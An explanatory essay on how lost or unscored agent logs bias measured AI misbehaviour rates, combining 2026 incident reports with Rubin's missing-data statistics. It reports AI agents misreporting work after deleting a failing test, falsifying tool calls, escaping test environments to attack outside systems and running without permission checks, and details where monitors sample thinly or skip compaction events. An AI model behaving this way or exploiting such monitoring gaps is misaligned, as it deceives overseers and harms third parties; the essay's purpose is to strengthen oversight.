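# When Monitoring Logs Are Missing Exactly Where AI Agents Misbehave

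## What agent logs record and how safety rates are computed from them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, over many steps and with little human input. Companies that build or use agents want to know how often their agents misbehave, for example by deleting something without permission or reporting work they did not do. People cannot watch every agent at work, so companies calculate these rates from logs, which are records made by the agents and the computer systems around them. The rates are reliable enough when the logs are complete, but they can mislead when the runs in which agents misbehave are also the runs with missing records. Statisticians have studied missing data for decades, and aviation and medicine have long experience with unreported events. Their work can help people judge how far to trust a safety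 figure for AI agents.

### One coding task and its transcript

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small job from real use, in which an agent had to update a software project's integration tests, which automatically check that the parts of a program still work together. The agent could not convert one of the tests, so it deleted that test. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but its closing summary listed the integration tests as converted, with a tick.

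A run is one agent's attempt at one task. A transcript is the stored record of a run, and it contains the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Telemetry means all the records a system emits about its activity, including transcripts, network logs (which outside addresses a machine contacted) and system logs (which files changed, which programs started). If an agent deletes a test, both the transcript and a system log could record it, so the deletion may still be detectable when one of the two is missing.

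A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads such records and flags misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. Some monitors work during the run and can block an action, while others read the transcript afterwards. Zhang's monitor gets a transcript and a written rubric. It returns a yes or no for whether the behaviour occurred, a note on whether the case was hard to judge, and a yes or no for whether the misbehaviour was severe. Misbehaviour counts as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

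### Why evaluators want the log and not just the score

If a grader had checked only whether the project's remaining tests passed, deleting the failing test would have helped the agent's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses examples like this to argue that a pass/fail score can misstate an agent's capabilities, fail to predict its performance in real use, and miss a dangerous action when the final answer is correct. An agent that fails through a syntax error also gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

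Kirgis and colleagues draw their main evidence from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service desk, talks to a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. They went through the logs of 13 models, looking first for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, then checked those tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine the expected answer broke the airline's own policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

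So the scores had been too low. The same logs also contained evidence of a safety problem that wasn't visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older models, had roughly equal scores, but one gave in about four times as often as the other.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests are not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut in a long task. That seems right, and the deleted test is a fair example. A harder objection to log reading is that AI models do most of it, and they make errors too. In their own data, GPT-5 judged 50 airline tasks and caught 92% of the 25 that the human check had found faulty. But it flagged 35 tasks in total, and about a third of those flags were wrong. That is accurate enough for finding candidates, but people would need to check a sample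 of the verdicts before using them to compute a rate.

They also tell evaluators to confirm log coverage before starting, which means checking that the log contains the instructions, actions and outcomes the question depends on. They call missing context the most common blocker. But this check applies only to transcripts the evaluator already has, so it can't detect a run that left no transcript.

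### From the event to the count

There are seven stages between an agent deleting a test and a percentage appearing on a dashboard, and a record can be lost after any stage except the last.

The first stage is the event, such as an agent deleting a test. The second is capture, when the software around the agent records the action. The third is storage, when the record is saved somewhere that will outlast the machine the agent worked on. That machine is often a container, a temporary, isolated environment that the system resets or deletes. The fourth is retention, which means keeping the transcript until someone needs it, possibly months later. Anthropic found out in August 2026 about an incident from January, in test transcripts that its first search had missed and that a ninety-day deletion rule would have erased.

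The fifth stage is selection, where a rule determines which transcripts a monitor reads. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two arrangements at AI companies. In one, a single strong monitor covers nearly all internal coding traffic, and the small remainder is mostly in custom or local setups. In the other, two monitors each read a limited share of traffic, with heavier sampling of the riskiest categories.

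Coverage is the share of runs that are both logged and read by a monitor, and it is hard to determine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had put its unmonitored traffic below 0.1%. Later, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) lists the fraction of activity that was monitored as one of the exercise's two main questions. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only some 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that reached OpenAI's stronger models by another internal route. Much of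 the difference between these figures and OpenAI's probably comes from which traffic is included in the denominator. Actual coverage may also be lower than METR's estimates, because eligible traffic counts towards coverage only if a monitor read it.

Scoring is the sixth stage, and it usually happens in steps, each covering fewer transcripts than the last. After the August discovery, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan that used little compute looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, to an AI model for review. The model did not review anything the first scan missed. Human reviewers come last. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff read about 50.

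The last step is counting, and routine filtering at this stage can distort the safety rate. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through an example with agents that solve security puzzles, and they filter out every empty or incomplete run before the analysis. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to check whether refusals had depressed the scores, and they say that the choice should depend on the goal. The same filter could be a serious mistake when computing a misbehaviour rate, because an agent that breaks its own environment may well leave an incomplete run, which the filter would remove from both the numerator and the denominator.

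### The safety rate

The safety rate, as the term is used here, is the share of runs in which an agent misbehaved, as computed from the records. (A lower rate is better, despite the name.)

$$\text{safety rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which a monitor found misbehaviour}}{\text{runs that entered the count}}$$

Both the numerator and the denominator of a safety rate depend on the seven stages. Zhang's study of about 8,600 real coding sessions has a typical pair of results. In a public dataset called SWE-chat, agents severely weakened the monitoring or review of their work in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, and severely oversold their success in 1.8% of 4,788. Both rates come from the same dataset, but the second denominator is smaller by 202 sessions. That is more than twice the number of severe cases in the second count, about 86, so a modest amount of misbehaviour among the sessions left out of that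 count would noticeably change the 1.8% rate.

Company figures are less clearly defined. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, or runs, over five months, with about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. The numerator therefore includes staged misbehaviour and leaves out any real misbehaviour that the monitor missed, so dividing it by "tens of millions" gives a rate of alerts rather than of misbehaviour. Denominators can be vague too. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs after its models got into outside companies' systems during security tests, and Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked in a letter which period, models and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the three incidents found were the only ones.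 Even a complete count of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing what the runs covered.

### Ten thousand runs, and four ways to miss forty

The examples throughout use one made-up fleet of agents. A company's agents complete 10,000 runs and break a rule in 100 of them, so the true rate is 1%. No one at the company knows that number, because the staff have only their records and their monitor's flags.

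Suppose that, given a true record, the monitor flags every run that broke a rule and no others. Suppose also that it misses 40 of the 100 runs that broke a rule.

| What happened to the 40 runs | Flagged | Runs in the count | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record was made | 60 | 9,960 | 0.602% |
| The record was lost | 60 | 9,960 | 0.602% |
| The record exists, but no monitor scored it | 60 | 10,000 | 0.600% |
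| The record is false | 60 | 10,000 | 0.600% |

The third row's figure holds if the dashboard divides by all stored transcripts, scored or not. Every row rounds to 0.6%, so the company would see the same reassuring rate in all four cases, even though the underlying problems are quite different.

A run may go unrecorded because an engineer started the agent from a private script that sends nothing to the company's log store. No later search will find a transcript, so the best evidence left would be some other trace of the run, such as a bill for computing time.

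Loss is different because the record once existed. The best-studied case is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, set up a shared message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most of which lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Container resets were one cause, and some transcripts broke off early. To estimate how much was missing, they used the message board as a second record. They drew 100 messages from it, looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. When a transcript stops short, it can still be hard to tell whether the system lost the rest or never wrote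 it.

In the same incident, some records were never scored by a monitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's monitors of agents' written reasoning did not run on the security evaluations involved. They add that METR had earlier found that Anthropic's monitoring missed all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. This kind of gap is the easiest of the four to fix because someone can still read the transcripts later, as Anthropic did in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

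A false record is the worst kind to have, because it adds to the apparent coverage. A monitor reads the transcript, and the run is counted as clean. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified tool calls in over 7% of their transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they concede that a good enough falsification might not be visible in a transcript.

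Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current agents still seem rather bad at concealment, since the recent incidents left plenty of traces in reasoning, logs and other telemetry. That is probably true, but this evidence has a similar catch, since people noticed these incidents largely because of the traces. Rein advises treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input.

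Suppose 1,000 of the fleet's 10,000 runs leave no usable record. If the losses are unrelated to what the agents did, the missing runs should include about 10 of the 100 bad runs and 990 of the others. The company then counts 90 bad runs in 9,000, and its rate is still 1%. But bad runs may be more likely to go missing, because misbehaviour tends to crash the environment or because an agent deleted the evidence. If 60 of the 100 are missing, the company counts 40 in 9,000 and publishes a rate of 0.44%. Statisticians call this second pattern informative missingness. The company has 9,000 records in both cases, and it may not be able to tell from them which case it is in. What can anyone conclude about all 10,000 runs when the bad ones are more likely to be missing?

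## How records of bad runs get lost without anyone intending it

Correcting for missing runs requires some idea of why they are missing. Even without tampering, bad runs can go missing more often if whatever made a run go wrong also made its record less likely to survive. This can result from ordinary engineering decisions, such as when to save a log, whose work to monitor, and how much of each kind of traffic to read. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the dangers the company's models pose, and from its posts around the same time.

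### Crashes, resets and very long runs

Software that records an agent's actions often holds the latest entries in the agent's container and sends them to permanent storage in batches. If the container crashes, the unsent entries are lost. When a power fault causes the crash, those entries are no more likely than any others to show misbehaviour. But when the agent causes it, say by deleting a system file, the deletion is one of its last actions, so the record of it is lost too. The remaining log looks like an ordinary run that stopped early.

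Resets also happen for reasons unrelated to any one run. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* mentions periodic waves of resets. These waves affect good and bad runs alike, but a run that lasts two days goes through more of them than one that lasts an hour.

Long runs can also lose records because systems often cap the length of a run or the size of its log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the runs in which Anthropic's models got into outside companies' systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Suppose a log keeps only the first eight hours of every run, and an agent that breaks a rule once is equally likely to do so at any hour. The log would miss the bad action in 20% of the bad ten-hour runs and 76% of the bad 34-hour runs, but in none of the runs that finish within eight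 hours. A monitor would probably score the transcripts missing the bad action as clean.

Long runs are probably also more likely to include misbehaviour. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every security challenge is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it, including ways that go outside the test. Such an agent may also keep trying for many hours, so the same impossible task can produce both the misbehaviour and an overlong log.

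OpenAI's monitoring had a gap of this kind. When an agent fills its working memory, it condenses the contents to make room for more work, which engineers call compaction. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's monitor skipped these events. Short runs never need compaction, so the gap affected longer ones. METR estimated that it left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The estimate is rough because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to measure the gap. OpenAI staff had found the problem before METR arrived and fixed it during the visit. Malfunctions seem to have mattered much less, since the information METR saw suggested that the monitor failed on under 0.2% of requests.

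None of this measures how much more often bad runs lose their records to crashes or cut-offs than good runs do. A direct measurement would have to compare the two loss rates, but nobody knows which of the lost runs were bad.

### People and tools outside the monitor

A monitor can also miss a run because of who started it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report, describes an incident that began with an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor covered with its automated after-the-fact monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off. Those subagents weren't monitored either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which are programs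 that people have running or queued on the cluster.

People discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The company knows roughly how much damage was done, but it can't tell whether the deletion was an accident or something worse. The agent's written reasoning would have been most useful for answering that question.

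The case also suggests that people tend to hear about unmonitored incidents that cause visible damage. Missing jobs are hard to overlook, but if the subagent had instead read files it shouldn't have, everything would have kept running and quite possibly no one would have known. A list of known incidents from unmonitored work is therefore skewed towards visible damage and is not a reliable count of how many occurred.

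Runs outside the monitor may be worse than the rest, partly because a company's standard tools usually include both permission checks and logging, while a custom or outdated setup may have neither. In this incident, the agents with the fewest restrictions were also the ones with no records. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists it as a case of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources", and each of those conditions makes the others more serious. But staff with exemptions may also be specialists who watch their agents closely, so their runs could be better than average. A company can't find out which is true by comparing the two groups, since one of them has no records.

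Records can also leave out whole customers, since some businesses have had agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. The company now plans to keep data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may consist of many requests that each look harmless. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Customers choose these agreements for their own reasons, so there is no reason to assume that those who have them are a random sample of all customers.

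METR estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic through the Responses API, the company's interface for calling its models, was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covers traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, including Codex agents, and describes the system up to 21 July 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that the range excludes agents on an internal research service, whose volume of traffic METR could not estimate. When the exercise began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, though METR heard that OpenAI had monitored a subset of them between March and June.

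### Low sampling where the risk turned out to be

Reading every transcript with a strong AI model costs a lot, so companies sample. Random sampling does no harm to a rate if every run has the same chance of selection. Anthropic uses different chances for different kinds of internal traffic, and ai.rud.is gives the rates from the August report:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
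|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic reviewed most heavily where it expected an agent's actions to matter most, in the coding tools that its own staff use every day, which seems sensible. But according to ai.rud.is, all the cyber-evaluation incidents fell in the category with the 0.2% rate. This is a catch-all for calls to Anthropic's models that involve tools but do not come from a common coding agent. A security test that an outside partner built with its own software would fit that description. Anthropic is less specific in its post of 31 August,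 where it says that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The link between the incidents and the 0.2% rate therefore rests on one reader's account of the report, though Anthropic's own description is consistent with it.

If a monitor picks whole runs at random at that rate, and each of three incidents is one run, the chance that it reads at least one of them is

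$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^3 \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. In other words, the monitor would miss all three more than 99 times in 100.

The chance of sampling a bad run may have been higher than 0.6%. That figure counts each of the three incidents as one run, but one incident was four runs against the same target. With six bad runs, the chance rises to 1.2% if the monitor samples whole runs. It could be far higher if the monitor samples single calls to a model. A run of ten hours or more could easily contain 500 calls, and at 0.2% per call the chance of sampling at least one is about 63%, although the sampled call may show nothing wrong. The 5% monitor in the table may also have covered some of the same traffic.

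Monitoring did not bring the incidents to light. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The law firm Lowenstein reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six affected runs across three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. A monitor that read 0.2% of those runs would have read about 282 transcripts, almost certainly all clean.

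Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts in its review because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic found only while preparing transcripts to share with METR. One of them contained the January incident that surfaced in August. The 141,006 runs were therefore those in which Anthropic *believed* a model could have got online, and a run could be left out because Anthropic wrongly believed it had no internet access. A later, much wider scan found the same four incidents and, Anthropic reports, no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring about runs with transcripts, at least where the transcript contained a web address or some other sign of internet access that the scan's first stage could detect.

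Bad runs were also likely to be concentrated in this kind of work. Anthropic observes that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a single security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, or 8%, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. This rate can't be compared directly with one in 23,500, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and removed their normal safeguards, but it does show how much misbehaviour a single task can produce.

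Uneven sampling can badly distort the measured rate of bad runs when most of them are in the group that is read least. In the made-up fleet of 10,000 runs, say 8,000 are ordinary coding runs, of which 20 are bad, and 2,000 are security tests, of which 80 are bad. A monitor reads 2,000 of the coding runs (25%) and four of the security tests (0.2%). On average it finds five bad coding runs, and about 85% of the time it finds no bad security tests. When it finds none, the dashboard shows a rate of about 0.25%, a quarter of the true rate of 1%. Giving more weight to runs from the lightly sampled group corrects this on average, but four tests are too few for a reliable estimate.

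If the heavily sampled actions really are the riskiest, the distortion goes the other way, and the raw rate of misbehaviour among the transcripts a monitor reads will be too high. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research centre GovAI, recommends that companies publish the monitored share of model outputs for each type of deployment, which seems clearly better than a single overall figure. The paper also notes that only Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to have published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring.

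Uneven sampling also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. As thezvi paraphrases it, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relied only on the internal version of the report.) The argument is fairly strong where a monitor reads 25% of the traffic, since it then has a 58% chance of reading at least one of three independent occasions. At 0.2%, it takes about 350 occasions to reach an even chance. The monitor must also recognise the problem when it reads it. thezvi objects that Anthropic had not noticed its models hacking real websites until events at another company prompted it to look, and asks whether it would notice next time.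 That's a fair question, although much of Anthropic's new monitoring dates from after those incidents.

### One switch for a safeguard and its log

In the contractor case, the missing records were a log of warnings, and nearly all the underlying conversations were still available to check later. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These classifiers can block a reply, and they normally also record what they flagged so that staff can review it. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this protection, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that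 this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them not very strictly, and the great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The gap came from a single setting, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Losing both is worse than losing either one. Someone would probably notice if only the blocking failed, because warnings would pile up in the log, and the classifier would still stop dangerous replies if only the logging failed. With both off, dangerous replies can get through and leave no flags in the log.

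This loss of records is also about as one-sided as possible, because a log of flags contains an entry only when something looks dangerous. Switching it off removes every entry about suspicious conversations and nothing about harmless ones, which never had entries. The resulting empty log looks exactly like the log of 50,000 people who never asked for anything dangerous. A company that computed a misuse rate from it would get zero, and the denominator of 133 million exchanges would make that rate look reliable.

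Anthropic could repair much of the damage because it had kept the conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes.

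This is decent evidence that the gap did little harm. Anthropic also said, according to The Next Web, that most of the conversations were short, and serious help with a weapon would probably take repeated conversations over weeks. It is weaker evidence for a misuse rate. Dividing 62 by 133 million wouldn't give that rate, because the 62 are transcripts and the 133 million are exchanges, and one transcript can hold many exchanges. Reading flagged transcripts also shows only how many flags were false alarms. To learn how much Sonnet 5 missed, staff would need to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

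Anthropic also concluded that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are similar ones it doesn't know about. That seems right. The company's February risk report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since revised its February rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". The classifiers stayed off for about two months after that report came out.

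### What the two companies have changed

Anthropic's main addition for its tests is a classifier that works while the agent is running. When an agent tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments. If it works, people will discover these events within moments instead of months. But it also creates a new kind of incomplete run, since a task that ends early leaves a short transcript and often no score. Routine filtering would remove these runs, and the incidents would go uncounted unless the alerts were counted separately.

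Other changes affect whose work is monitored. Besides extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal agent use, Anthropic was building controls at the end of August to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Those controls address the situation behind the deleted jobs fairly directly, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped those subagents from skipping their permission checks. But the August report, which covers the period to 15 July, still described monitoring that did not reach all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The extension described in the later post also leaves out some internal agent use.

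Partners that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now also have rules. They should check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed off as intended, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. The network records are especially useful because they can reveal that a run is on the open internet even when everyone believes the environment is closed.

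Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the three incidents from July. The live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The new after-the-fact monitors would have caught two of the incidents and missed the third, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. So full coverage would not have guaranteed a correct count. Tests like these also cover only incidents that somebody has already found.

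OpenAI has told METR that it fixed every flaw METR found that affected its production safeguards, and that it has considerably changed which traffic it intends to monitor. METR has not checked either statement, and its coverage estimates describe the system before this expansion. In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the current arrangement. Probes first check a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and further automated investigation, and then people respond. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic. These audits are probably the most useful part for finding lost runs, provided they start from a list of runs that the monitoring system did not produce, such as the billing records for computing time.

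## Rubin's three kinds of missing data, applied to agent logs

A disk fault, a rule for saving storage and an agent that crashes its own container can each leave 1,000 runs without a record, but each loss needs a different correction. Statisticians usually sort such cases by a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin asked when an analyst can ignore the cause of the loss and still get the right answer. Until then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018), analysts usually assumed that data went missing entirely by chance.

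### Treating the loss as part of the data

For each run, let Y = 1 if the agent misbehaved and Y = 0 if it did not. Let R = 1 if a usable record of the run exists and R = 0 if not. X stands for whatever the company knows about every run, even those with no transcript, such as the type of task listed in its job scheduler. Rubin's main step was to treat R as a random variable with its own probabilities. The joint distribution then splits into two parts:

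$$f(Y, R \mid X, \theta, \psi) = f(Y \mid X, \theta)\; f(R \mid Y, X, \psi)$$

The first part describes how often agents misbehave, and the company wants to know θ. The second part, the missing-data mechanism, describes how records get lost. In the simplest case, ψ is two capture rates: c1, the chance that a run with misbehaviour leaves a usable record, and c0, the same chance for a run without it.

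The original papers code missingness in opposite ways. Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019) point out in *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process* that Rubin's "missing data indicator" equals 1 when a value is present. Mohan and Pearl use 1 for a missing value.

### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

Records are missing completely at random (MCAR) if *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*' condition holds, that every case has the same probability of being missing:

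$$f(R \mid Y, X, \psi) = f(R \mid \psi)$$

If a disk fault destroys one transcript in ten regardless of content, the lost transcripts are missing completely at random. The surviving transcripts are then a random sample of the fleet's transcripts, and the company can estimate its safety rate directly from them.

Records are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of a loss may depend on X but, among runs with the same X, does not depend on Y:

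$$f(R \mid Y, X, \psi) = f(R \mid X, \psi)$$

In the made-up fleet, 20 of the 8,000 coding runs and 80 of the 2,000 security tests are bad. To save storage, the company keeps a random 95% of the coding transcripts and a random 70% of the security transcripts. Security tests are more often bad and lose a larger share of their records, but within each type of task, a bad run's transcript is as likely to be kept as any other. The name "missing at random" is unfortunate because the loss is random only within each type of task, and Mohan and Pearl list several writers who have called it a misnomer.

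A record can also be partly missing, and under MAR the missingness can depend on the part that was observed. Suppose staff read the first hour of every transcript and continue only if that hour looks suspicious. The unread hours are probably cleaner than the ones they read, but an analyst can adjust for the difference because the first hour, which determined whether staff continued, is available for every transcript.

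Records are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of losing a record depends on Y even among runs with the same X. For example, when an agent deletes a system file and crashes its own container, the misbehaviour itself causes the loss. In one version of the fleet described earlier, 60 of the 100 bad runs and 940 of the other 9,900 left no record, so c1 is 0.40 and c0 is about 0.90.

Rubin's paper did not mention MCAR, according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), but used a related idea, data "observed at random". Some later writers define MCAR more loosely. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) lets missingness depend on background variables, so the storage rule could count as MCAR under its definition. This section follows Mohan and Pearl's stricter definition, though the choice of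 label doesn't change the arithmetic.

### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

The argument for ignoring the mechanism uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the available data for given values of θ and ψ. A run with no record could have been bad or not, so its contribution adds up both possibilities:

$$\sum_{y=0}^{1} f(y \mid X, \theta)\; f(R = 0 \mid y, X, \psi)$$

Under MAR the second factor is the same for y = 0 and y = 1, so it moves outside the sum. The remaining probabilities add to 1, which leaves only f(R = 0 | X, ψ). That expression does not contain θ, so the missing run contributes nothing to the estimate of misbehaviour, and the analyst can work from the recorded runs. Under MNAR the second factor stays inside the sum, and the analyst needs to know something about ψ to estimate misbehaviour.

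Rubin also required θ and ψ to be "distinct". Roughly, any misbehaviour rate must be possible with any loss rate, so that learning one does not rule out any value of the other. Bayesian analysis also needs prior beliefs about the two to be independent. An auditor comparing several companies might reasonably doubt that independence, since a company that is careless with its logs may be careless with its agents too. The amount of loss would then be evidence about misbehaviour, which an analyst who ignored the loss mechanism would discard.

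*A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that if both conditions hold, the analyst can leave out the model of the loss and draw the same conclusions from the likelihood. Rubin showed that no weaker general conditions guarantee this. For inference based on repeated sampling, the usual basis for significance tests, he required the data to be observed at random as well as missing at random. Roughly, the loss must not depend on the recorded values either.

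Statisticians now call a loss that meets these conditions ignorable, a word that Rubin's paper did not use and that is easy to misread. Under the storage rule, the company keeps on average 7,600 coding transcripts with 19 bad runs and 1,400 security transcripts with 56. A dashboard that pools them would report 75 in 9,000, or 0.83%. The correct calculation takes the rate for each type (0.25% and 4%) and weights it by that type's share of the whole fleet:

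$$0.8 \times 0.25\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 1\%$$

So the analyst can ignore the mechanism, but not X.

Rubin's definition of MAR has caused confusion. Bonnéry and Sedransk count twelve ways to read it and argue that only one fits Rubin's own examples. On that reading, MAR concerns the particular pattern of loss that occurred and the values that survived. Later writers call this "realised MAR", and use "everywhere MAR" for a mechanism that would meet the condition for any data and any pattern of loss. If a company loses no transcripts in March, its March data are automatically realised MAR, but the same logging system could still destroy the records of bad runs in April. Anyone vouching for the system, rather than for one month's figures, needs it to be everywhere MAR.

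### The same loss with different variables on file

Suppose the company applies the same storage rule, but its scheduler didn't record the type of task. Of the 100 bad runs, 75 still have a transcript, compared with 8,925 (about 90%) of the other 9,900. For an analyst who can't see the type of task, whether a transcript is missing depends on misbehaviour, which makes the loss MNAR. Recording the type only inside the transcripts would not help, because the analyst also needs it for the runs whose transcripts are missing.

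The same applies to impossible tasks, which can cause both misbehaviour and cut-off logs. If the company has a reliable list of which tasks were impossible, and their impossibility fully explains why bad runs lose more records, the loss is MAR. Without the list, it is MNAR.

It therefore helps to collect more information about every run. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes auxiliary variables, such as measurements taken before or after treatment, that help analysts draw conclusions from incomplete data. For agents, these could be bills for computing time or network logs stored on another machine.

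Adding every available variable can make an estimate worse, though, and Mohan and Pearl mention earlier warnings about this. Suppose a disk fault destroys 1,000 of the fleet's 10,000 transcripts at random, 10 of them from bad runs. Engineers open a ticket whenever a run breaks a rule or its log is missing, which produces 90 tickets for bad runs with a transcript and 1,000 for missing logs. An analyst who includes tickets as a variable would see that every ticketed run with a transcript was bad and assume the same of the 1,000 without one. The analyst would then estimate that 10.9% of runs were bad, when the true rate is 1%. The tickets cause this error, even though the logs were lost at random, because either misbehaviour or a missing log triggers one.

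### Selection models and pattern-mixture models

Rubin's way of splitting the joint distribution, with misbehaviour first and loss second, is called a selection model. In the early 1990s the statistician Roderick Little developed an alternative, the pattern-mixture model, which splits it the other way round:

$$f(Y, R \mid X) = f(Y \mid R, X)\; f(R \mid X)$$

This treats the recorded runs and the missing runs as two populations, each with its own rate of misbehaviour. In the fleet where 60 of the 100 bad runs left no record, 90% of runs have a record, with a rate of 0.44%, and 10% do not, with an unknown rate q:

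$$\text{true rate} = 0.9 \times 0.44\% + 0.1 \times q$$

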